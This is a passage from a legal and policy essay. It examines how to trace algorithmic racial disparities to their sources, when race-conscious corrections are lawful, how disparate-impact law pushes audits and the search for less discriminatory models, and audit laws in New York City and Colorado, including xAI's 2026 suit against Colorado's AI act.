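The usual approach divides a gap into a direct part, between people who are alike in other respects, and an indirect part that runs through something else, such as schooling. Here is an invented lender:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Have a high school diploma | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate with a diploma | 70% | 65% |
| Approval rate without one | 30% | 25% |
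| Overall approval rate | 62% | 49% |

If Black applicants had diplomas as often as white applicants, and the lender treated them as it does now, it would approve 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 25 = 57 percent of them. So the difference in diploma rates accounts for 8 of the 13 points, and the other 5 are a direct difference in approval between Black and white applicants with the same schooling.

This calculation assumes that no hidden factor affects the result. If applicants with wealthy parents are more likely both to finish school and to get loans, some of the 8 points are an effect of wealth. If Black applicants with diplomas have less family wealth than white applicants with diplomas, some of the 5 points are too.

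*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) applies a more elaborate version, with a weaker assumption about hidden factors, to 89,465 mortgage records from New York State in 2022. It attributes about 77 percent of the racial gap in denials to indirect paths. But an indirect path can still lead back to the lender. One applicant may have a thin credit history because this lender turned him down five years ago, another because a different lender did. The 77 percent figure combines both cases, and a defense based on the contracting cases would cover only the first.

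The result also depends on whom the researcher treats as equally qualified. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) call this choice the "reference qualification" and illustrate it with *Griggs*. Duke Power gave white and Black workers with the same education the same chance of a transfer, so comparing workers with the same education shows no discrimination, but comparing workers equally able to do the job shows a lot. Governments face the same choice in a disparity study when they decide which firms count as able to do the work.

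Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates an employer's discrimination from that of earlier employers. Hiring managers rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs:

- **Set A** had distinctively white names and the work experience typical of white applicants.
- **Set B** had distinctively Black names and the same experience as set A.
- **Set C** had distinctively Black names and less experience, in line with an earlier study of how often employers turned Black applicants away.

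Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B, which measures the managers' own direct discrimination, was small and statistically insignificant. Most of the gap came from the experience that earlier employers had denied to Black applicants. The managers knew about this history but did not adjust for it. Under the contracting test, a public employer in their position could correct only the small part of the gap that it had caused.

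Bias is easier to trace when one agency makes decisions in stages and keeps records of each. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 200,000 allegations of child maltreatment. Cases were assigned to staff nearly at random, so each worker received a similar mix, and differences in their decisions show how they treat Black and white children at equal risk. Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of this disparity and investigators for the rest.

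This is close to the evidence a contracting defense needs, but it does not show what the remedy should be. The disparity was concentrated in cases where future maltreatment was likely, so the agency may have been leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), by the same researchers, found that investigators recorded the wrong race for 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children, which hid about 24 percent of the disparity in placements.

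### Can race be a cause?

Some scholars doubt that the direct effect of race is a meaningful quantity. The statistician Paul Holland's maxim was "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a different race. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), Greiner and Rubin replied in 2011 that researchers can manipulate what a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a résumé. Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 to treat race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, neighborhood and dialect, and to study each one separately.

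The standard method compares two people who are identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that this experiment is impossible and also that it assumes race can be separated from everything that goes with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the second objection with the example of a prosecutor reading arrest files. The prosecutor expects to see a Black man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, but not a white man, so the neighborhood means something different in each man's file even if the files are identical except for race.

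Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides wrongly assume that measuring a causal effect requires holding everything else equal. A researcher can instead let neighborhood and criminal record vary as they typically do between the groups and still measure a causal effect on the prosecutor's decision. This choice can change the finding. When Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favor Hispanic candidates, he found no preference when other traits were held equal and a clear preference when they varied with ethnicity.

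An agency deciding how large a remedy should be can avoid part of this dispute. It needs to estimate the effect of its own past conduct, which could have been different, whatever one thinks about race. The agency can ask how today's gap would differ if its officials had approved qualified Black applicants as often as qualified white ones. But it still has to choose which characteristics to hold equal when deciding which applicants were equally qualified. If officials used neighborhood as a reason to reject Black applicants, comparing only applicants from similar neighborhoods would understate the effect of the agency's conduct.

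### A 12-point gap with three sources

Suppose the agency with the 12-point gap somehow learns what caused it. The agency's own biased past decisions, which the software learned from, account for 5 points, training data from the vendor for 4, and unequal schooling for 3.

| Source | Share of the gap | Correction for the agency's own discrimination | Correction if passive participation also counts |
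|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's past decisions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendor's training data | 4 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| Unequal schooling | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 5 or 9 |

The passive participant doctrine covers governments whose spending supports a discriminating industry. The agency could raise the Black approval rate from 48 to 53 percent without the doctrine, and might reach 57 percent with it. The vendor's 4 points would count if the vendor had discriminated while the agency was paying it, but probably not if it bought the records from companies the agency never dealt with. Ho and Xiang give a similar example, in which an agency trains a hiring algorithm on a technology company's data and cannot easily show its own responsibility for the company's bias.

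In either case, the agency cannot remedy the schooling gap unless it can tie that gap to identified discrimination of its own. Since the recent Supreme Court rulings, a judge may also ask which specific legal violations produced the first 5 points.

These limits apply only to corrections that use race. The agency could retrain the software without its old decisions and demand better data from the vendor, which might remove 9 points without classifying anyone by race. It would have to consider those steps before using race. If retraining removed only 3 of the agency's own 5 points, because other variables carried the same bias, the racial correction could be no larger than 2 points.

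No real agency would know its share exactly. If the estimate of 5 points has a standard error of 2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9. An agency that corrects by 5 points when its true share is 1 gives Black applicants 40 approvals per 1,000 that its own discrimination does not justify. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a correction of 1 point, which would leave most of the likely harm uncorrected. With a standard error of 3, the interval includes zero and the estimate falls short of the usual threshold in disparity studies, although the Fourth Circuit accepted weaker evidence in a North Carolina case.

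More data would narrow the interval but would not fix a bad method. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied three causal methods to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that Black defendants received scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people, depending on the method. All three methods held criminal history equal, so they leave out any police discrimination that lengthened Black defendants' records. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead reports a range of values consistent with the data. For race, it found a large "spurious" effect, an association that comes from shared background causes. For sex, the range was so wide that it included zero.

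The split also assumes that each cause contributes a fixed amount to the gap, regardless of the other. Suppose that removing the agency's old decisions cuts the gap by 6 points if the agency does it first, but by only 4 if the vendor has already replaced its data. The total is 9 points either way, so the vendor's share is 3 or 5, depending on the order. The table's 5 for the agency and 4 for the vendor are averages of the two orders. A challenger would argue that the agency's share is 4, the agency would argue for 6, and no contracting case settles which figure is right. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how causes interact in this way in hiring. Software that reads résumés may be unbiased alone but contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm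 and cutoff.

### Michigan's 20 points and Wisconsin's two models

Ho and Xiang illustrate the premise by re-arguing *Gratz*. A court would ask whether there was a strong basis in evidence that Michigan's past practices discriminated, rather than whether the university considered each applicant individually. They suggest looking at its preference for the children of alumni, its segregated past, and a former president who was a prominent eugenicist. In their example, the alumni preference put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage, which matches the bonus Michigan gave them. Michigan would also have to ask whether alumni would stop donating and volunteering without the preference.

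The 20-point disadvantage is hypothetical, and Michigan's own table makes it implausible. The child of an alumnus received 4 points, so the average disadvantage would be 4 points even if every white applicant and no minority applicant had an alumnus for a parent. If 10 percent of white applicants and 2 percent of minority applicants did, which is also invented but more realistic, it would be about a third of a point. Earlier practices may have done more damage, but the university would need to show that they still lowered the scores of current applicants, and there is no obvious way to measure the effect of a eugenicist president in points.

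An alumni preference is also neutral on its face, so it violates the Constitution only if the university adopted it for racial reasons. Ho and Xiang mention a possible sign of such intent at Harvard, where admissions files referred to "lineage of more than usual weight". And if Michigan had found that its preference harmed minority applicants, the obvious remedy would have been to abolish it. The re-argued case illustrates the kind of question a court must answer under the contracting test, but an accurate answer would probably not have led the court to uphold the 20 points.

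The other illustration, *State v. Loomis* (2016), is more convincing. A Wisconsin court considered a COMPAS score when it sentenced Loomis, who objected that the tool took his sex into account. The state replied that COMPAS assessed everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the practice because men reoffend more often than women, and a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both sexes.

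Ho and Xiang ask why the records show this gap between men and women. Courts may have convicted women less often for the same conduct out of leniency. Suppose 50 of every 100 released men commit a new offense and courts convict 40 of them, while 40 of every 100 released women commit one and courts convict 24. The recorded gap is 16 points. If courts had convicted the women who offended at the men's rate of 80 percent, they would have convicted 32, and the gap would be 8. Half the recorded difference would then come from leniency. Wisconsin could still defend treating men and women separately, but with half the difference in scores.

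The example suits the contracting argument because courts both use the tool and produced part of the bias in its data, but the correction is hard to carry out. Offenses that never led to a conviction are missing from the records, so the 50 and the 40 would have to come from surveys or some other source. Police and prosecutors also influence convictions. Ho and Xiang point to research that isolates discretion at each stage of the criminal process, which might separate the courts' share of the bias. The correction would also raise women's risk scores, putting women awaiting sentence at a disadvantage because courts had been lenient to others.

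### Choosing among definitions of fairness

Common definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and engineers have little guidance on which to use. Ho and Xiang argue that the source of a bias can help engineers choose. Knowing why a gap exists rules out some definitions.

Error rates can be misleading if the training data contain the agency's own biased decisions. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants were qualified, and officials accepted 90 of the white applicants but only 60 of the Black applicants. A model trained on those decisions approves 81 of the 90 and 54 of the 60, and none of the qualified people whom officials rejected. An auditor who treats the officials' decisions as correct finds a true positive rate of 90 percent in both groups and reports no problem. Among all the qualified applicants, the rates are 81 percent for white applicants and 54 percent for Black applicants.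 Without an independent measure of who was qualified, the auditor can't rely on equal true positive rates.

If a variable means different things in different groups, it is better to change how the model uses it. In Ho and Xiang's hiring example, a company that knew only about the hiring gap might lower the cutoff for minority applicants. If it also knew that these applicants had felt alienated in computer science electives, it could instead give those courses less weight for them, which would help strong candidates in particular.

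When unequal schooling has left fewer people in one group able to do the work, a rule of equal approval rates requires the agency to make up for what the schools did. A rule of equal error rates among qualified applicants better matches the agency's own responsibility. Choosing that rule depends on a legal view about who should remedy the schools' failures, and someone who believes every public body should help do so could reasonably prefer equal approval rates.

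An institution that traces an algorithm's bias to its source can also lose its legal basis for correcting it. Ho and Xiang admit that the company in their example may bear no responsibility for how colleges treated minority students. If a public employer learned that its model was biased for this reason, it would know which correction to make but could not use the contracting cases to defend making it by race.

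### What researchers have traced in government systems

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which Ho co-wrote, comes closest to fully explaining one agency's disparity. It estimates that the Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency does not know anyone's race. The researchers used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, and estimated race from names and neighborhoods.

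Much of the disparity was among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used data from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show who underpaid, including people the usual system would not have picked. They then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

| How the agency chooses claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
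|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whether Black claimants are audited more or less often than others depends on which errors the audits target. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The agency concentrated on overclaimed credits, which selected for the first kind of error. Auditing for total underpayment would cost more per audit but recover more money.

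The researchers traced much of the disparity to the agency's own choice of target. The agency did not see taxpayers' race, and nothing in the study suggests that it chose the target to burden Black taxpayers, so it would struggle to identify a constitutional violation. But it can change the target without identifying one, because the new rule would not mention race either. The contracting cases therefore have little to do with the remedy.

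Developers can also use an agency's past decisions as the outcome a model learns to predict. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a national child-welfare model in South America that used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. The model predicted whether a child would enter a state program that involved separation from the family, but officials presented its scores as the child's risk of harm. The developers had chosen this outcome from five candidates because it was the easiest to predict. If caseworkers had separated some families too readily, the model would learn to flag similar families. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

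Barcelona's public employment agency is an example of an institution with missing records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies there from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, an insignificant difference. But staff shortlisted 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men for middle-salary jobs, and 9.00 percent of women and 11.87 percent of men for full-time jobs.

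These gaps could have come from who registered, how the vendor's search platform ranked candidates, or whom the staff picked. Galdón-Clavell could not separate these effects because the vendor kept its ranking method secret, and the agency did not record staff members' search terms or the candidates the platform left out. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. The overall gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022 without any documented change to the system. A US agency with such records could prove a disparity but not how much of it the agency itself caused, and a correction based on the 2017 gap would have been far too large by 2022.

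### Does the approach protect too little?

The most serious objection is that most disparities have many sources, so a rule that holds each institution responsible only for its own part leaves most of the harm unaddressed. The evidence supports this. In the hiring experiment, earlier employers accounted for most of the gap, and in the invented agency 7 of the 12 points came from others. Some bias also comes from a history for which no single office is responsible. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, researchers removed race and religion from the training data and concluded that their models still learned bias that had accumulated over history.

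Ho and Xiang accept the objection and offer partial replies. Historians have documented how New Deal programs favored white Americans and how federal housing policy deepened segregation in the 1940s and 1950s, which strengthens the case that government caused today's disparities. In labor law, a company can inherit liability for discrimination by a firm it absorbs, so an agency should remain responsible for its past discrimination after it is reorganized. They also cite the passive participant doctrine. They find no fixed time limit, so an agency can go back as far as its evidence connects old acts to present disparities.

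The reply about reorganization is sound but helps few agencies. The historical reply is weaker, because a county benefits office did not write federal housing policy, and courts have long rejected "societal discrimination" as a basis for racial remedies. Even an institution's own past discrimination can stop justifying such remedies. In the 2007 case that ended Seattle's tiebreaker, the Supreme Court also considered Jefferson County, Kentucky, which had once run segregated schools. Because a court had since declared the district free of the effects of segregation, the justices no longer accepted that history as a basis for racial remedies.

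This narrowness is meant to keep governments from burdening people for harms that someone else caused. It does less damage in the case of software, because an agency can repair data and change targets without tracing responsibility. It is a real obstacle where only a correction by race would work, as with the computer science courses.

### Systems with no history of their own

A new model can still reflect an agency's past. If an agency trains it on twenty years of its own decisions, those decisions are the history that courts examine under the contracting test. General-purpose language models are harder to link to an agency's past, because someone else trained them on text from many sources.

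*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. Social biases appeared very early, while the models were learning from general text, and remained stable overall afterward. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a larger role for later stages. On its measure, bias in one open model was 17.8 percent after the first stage and roughly doubled when developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. The two studies measure bias differently, but both found that much of it arises before any agency could have bought the model.

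Even complete access to training data may not reveal the source of a model's bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) studied models from the same open family. For most occupations, the models tended to assume that a person was a woman more often than US labor statistics would justify, and each later stage of training strengthened this tendency. The fine-tuning text contained only 7.7 percent more female than male words, too little to explain the effect.

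An agency can add to a model's bias when it writes the standing instructions for assessing applications. *Position is Power* (2025) warns that each organization that instructs a model sees only its own instructions, so it cannot tell whether a bias comes from them, from someone else's, or from the combination. The agency can at least run the same applications with and without its own instructions. If the gap between racial groups is 12 points with them and 10 without, they add 2 points in that setting. The agency can fix this present mistake by rewriting the instructions, so it would not justify a racial preference.

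*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that model providers disclose their supply chains so that investigators can find out who was responsible for a discriminatory result. These disclosures would help an agency show which companies it had paid. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue, however, that no single participant can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates.

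The last objection concerns bias that an agency foresees. Developers can often test for a gap before release, and Ho and Xiang acknowledge that it is bad policy to bar an agency from acting on the result because it has no past discrimination to cite. They reply that the Court in *Ricci* did not object to careful design before a test is in use. That reasoning protects an agency that chooses better data or a different target, but it does not clearly protect one that adds a racial adjustment.

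Suppose a benefits office tests new software and predicts that it will wrongly reject 300 more Black applicants than white applicants each year. If no race-neutral change helps, the office can decline to use the software, but it cannot justify separate cutoffs by race by citing discrimination that has not happened. Using the software for a year might not provide that justification either, because even after those rejections, the office would still have to show that applying the same formula to everyone had broken the law.

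## Audit duties that rest on disparate-impact law instead

An institution with no past wrong to remedy can still have a legal reason to audit its software. Under disparate-impact law, a plaintiff does not have to trace a disparity to the institution's own history. Duke Power lost in *Griggs* even though it had not caused the gap in high school diplomas between Black and white men in North Carolina.

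### The three-step test

Courts generally decide these cases in three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out for employment:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is a business necessity, meaning that it demonstrably serves an important and legitimate goal.
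3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, one that the employer could find without undue hardship and that would serve the same goal with less disparate impact.

The third step used to be hard for plaintiffs, who might have to design a better promotion exam and show that it worked. Machine learning makes alternatives much easier to produce, because a developer can train hundreds of models on the same data and many will be about equally accurate. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

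In an invented example, 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The employer has trained two résumé-screening models, neither of which uses race. The first puts more weight on unbroken employment and the second on a work sample.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants interviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants among them | 75 | 75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 150 | 150 |
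| White applicants interviewed | 60 | 55 |
| Black applicants interviewed | 40 | 45 |
| Black rate as a share of the white rate | 67% | 82% |

An employer without racial data sees only the first three rows, in which the models are identical, and the audit supplies the other rows. If the employer then adopts model 2, it applies the same formula and cutoff to everyone, so two applicants with the same résumé and work sample get the same result regardless of race.

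Under this choice, at least five white applicants whom model 1 would have selected still do not get an interview. Kim's point about baselines answers their objection if neither model is in use yet, but not if the employer rescores people whom model 1 has already selected, which is close to what New Haven did in *Ricci*.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The two models can use the same variables. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025, revised May 2026), retraining a model from a different random starting point can materially change its impact while keeping its accuracy similar.

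In 2024, Emily Black, Kim and other scholars argued that this changes the second step as well as the third. If several models predict equally well, an employer can hardly say it needed the most harmful one, so it should have to look for a less harmful one before deploying any. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) says this would give companies an incentive to search, because they would fear liability if someone else found the alternative first. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites several federal and state regulators who had told companies to search during development.

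The duty to search for a less discriminatory alternative is less settled than some of this literature suggests. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) treats the duty as established in many contexts, while *Statistical Guarantees* says only that the doctrine potentially creates one. The ordinary three-step test leaves the burden of finding an alternative with the plaintiff. Title VII also makes an employer liable at the third step only if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative. An employer that finds a better model and rejects it has plainly refused, but one that never searched can argue that it had nothing to refuse. Unless courts accept the argument for a duty to search, disparate-impact law therefore also gives employers an incentive not to look.

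Plaintiffs are badly placed to search for a less discriminatory model themselves. The direct methods require the contested model or a large part of its training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets. Homeowners who sued State Farm in 2022 over its processing of insurance claims asked in their complaint whether an equally valid method would reduce the discriminatory impact, which is much easier than training the alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes that a plaintiff train small models, measure how accuracy trades off against the gap between groups, and extrapolate to a model of the size the company uses. That could show that a better model probably exists without the plaintiff having to build it.

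A developer, by contrast, can always train one more model. *Statistical Guarantees* addresses when to stop with an algorithm that gives a high-probability upper limit on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. The developer could show that limit to a court.

As a simplified example, suppose the developer decides in advance that a gap below 8 points would be a meaningful improvement, then retrains the model 60 times from random starting points and never gets one. If 5 percent of all such retrainings produced a gap that small, the chance of seeing none in 60 tries would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one retraining in twenty would produce a gap below 8 points.

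This evidence is useful, but it covers only retraining the same kind of model on the same data to predict the same outcome. The largest improvements often come from changing the model type, the data, or the outcome. In the health care study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the gap shrank because the researchers predicted illness instead of cost. A hospital could have retrained the cost model a thousand times, certified that further search was pointless, and still kept a badly biased system.

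A model's measured gap can also be small partly by chance. With 100 applicants in each group, as in the invented example, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points. If a developer trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap on those 200 people, the gap may reappear with the next 200, so the developer needs to check the chosen model on fresh data. The law also does not define "equally accurate" precisely. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual requirement as matching a baseline model that the company already considers fit to deploy, which gives the company some control over how accurate an alternative has to be.

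### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority and made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to stop reading the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its Title VI rules.

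An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to proceed together in *Mobley v. Workday* with a claim that a vendor's screening software had a disparate impact by age.

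The retreat matters more for the government bodies that Ho and Xiang had in mind. Title VI covers state and local agencies that take federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to the federal government. When a department repeals its rules, no one takes over enforcement, and a benefits office or parole board that depends on that department's money loses most of its federal reason to look for unintended disparities. A city still has a federal reason to look for them when it acts as an employer or landlord.

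### New York City's audit law and the states

New York City explicitly requires an audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes impact ratios by sex and race. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so model 1 in the example would have a ratio of 0.67 for Black applicants.

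The law sets no passing score and does not require an employer to fix a low ratio or look for a better model. It relies on publicity and on the possibility that a rejected applicant will use the published figure as the first step in a lawsuit under other statutes.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

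Enforcement has been weak as well. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain about a missing audit. A duty to audit changes little if breaking it has almost no consequences, whereas the duty under Executive Order 11246 came with inspections and the possible loss of federal contracts.

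Other states use audits as a defense, an exemption or a settlement term. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues over an automated tool. The quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results also count. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for disparate impact.

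From January 1, 2027, California's privacy rules generally require a business that lets software make significant decisions without human involvement to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tool used only to assess applicants' ability to perform is exempt if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A large employer that wants to avoid running a second, manual process therefore has a further reason to gather proof that its tool meets both conditions.

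### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado came closest to a general duty to audit. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the statute defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race, sex or another protected trait.

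A company that used such a system had to run a risk management program and assess the system's impact every year, as well as within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to describe any known or foreseeable discrimination risk and the steps taken to reduce it. The company also had to give people the system turned down an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. A developer whose own testing showed that its system had probably caused discrimination had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days, so the statute itself required developers to disclose evidence that could be used against them.

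If a company followed these procedures, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The presumption did not depend on how large a gap remained.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

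### The lawsuit and the Justice Department's argument

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court over the state's AI law. Free speech is central to the case, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins by calling AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains the company's argument that developing a model is an expressive act and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views on fairness and race. xAI also claimed that the law was too vague, burdened commerce between states and violated equal protection.

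The United States joined the suit on April 24, with no objection from Colorado, and raised only an equal protection claim. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the government makes two arguments under the Equal Protection Clause, the first being that disparate-impact liability "compels discrimination".

The government argues that any system produces some disparities between groups. Companies must monitor their systems and correct the risk of unlawful disparities before any court has found one, and the government expects that, faced with possible liability, they will adjust their software until the disparities disappear. According to its complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces in part, the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI", and "demographic calibration becomes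 the standard for compliance". On this view, the state is responsible for racial discrimination that it pressures private companies to commit.

The second argument is about an exemption in the law. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said this exemption covered discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Justice Scalia made a version of the argument about compulsion in *Ricci*. He wrote that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers act on the racial results of their policies, and he predicted that it would eventually conflict with equal protection. If the argument succeeds against Colorado, it will also apply to Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, which put the same kind of pressure on employers and landlords.

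### How well the argument holds up

Colorado has not answered the complaint, because both sides agreed to pause the case. But the state could draw much of its answer from the text of the statute.

The law prohibited only unlawful disparities. Under the three-step test, a disparity is lawful if the practice is necessary and nobody can show a better alternative. An employer that used model 1 because no other model predicted as well could have kept it. The statute set no target for any group. Its presumption applied to companies that assessed their systems and kept records, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that demographic calibration was the standard for compliance.

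Companies could also reduce an unlawful disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by choosing model 2 or repairing a faulty variable. In its complaint, the government calls all of this "demographic-conscious," but Kim's distinction between noticing race and classifying people by it applies here. If measuring a gap counts as discrimination, the audits that reveal deliberate discrimination against anyone, including white applicants, are suspect too.

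The government's argument about incentives is stronger. Proving business necessity is expensive and uncertain, and a cautious company might decide that matching group averages is the cheapest protection against a lawsuit. It could do this with separate cutoffs for each group, or with a fairness constraint that has no other purpose. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, Justice Kennedy warned that the threat of liability could lead to quotas. He therefore limited the doctrine by requiring plaintiffs to show that a policy caused the statistical gap, giving defendants room to justify their policies, and saying that courts should prefer race-neutral remedies. That decision is the best precedent for Colorado, though a Court that has since narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases of likely intentional discrimination may be less willing to accept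 the compromise.

The exemption is harder to defend, but it was narrower than the Justice Department's announcement suggests. It applied to systems used for the "sole purpose" of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A company could have used software to advertise jobs at more colleges, much as the employer in *Duffy v. Wolle* searched nationally. The exemption did not mention selecting among applicants. But a tool that shows a job advertisement only to members of one race also expands the pool, and the state would have excused that tool if it was used to redress historical discrimination, a purpose the Supreme Court has rejected as a basis for racial preferences since *Bakke*. Federal law would still have applied to the tool. Colorado could have met this objection by deleting a few words, whereas the objection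 to disparate-impact liability was to the statute's purpose.

### The replacement

Legislators replaced the law before any judge ruled on it. They introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and it passed its final readings by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14, and the 2024 law never took effect.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the main duties, which begin on January 1, 2027. Developers must document a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Companies that use the tool must tell people about it and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the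 tool's role in plain language. The person can then correct factual errors and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

None of these duties requires anyone to compare groups. If model 1 rejects a qualified Black applicant, she is told that software influenced the decision and can ask a person to review it. But she will not learn that the model selects 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white ones, and the employer is not required to find out.

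The law does leave an indirect reason to audit. It creates no new right to sue, but it provides for dividing fault between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor can no longer make its customers cover its liability for a biased product, so it has more reason to test the product first. The strength of this incentive depends on the strength of the underlying discrimination law.

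### Where the case stands

The lawsuit is still open. Under an order of April 27, 2026, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The attorney general may not investigate any violation of the 2024 law or its replacement, or enforce either law, until two weeks after the court decides that request, and he can't later pursue violations from that period. The order's wording is not limited to violations by xAI. As of mid-November, the only newer docket entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

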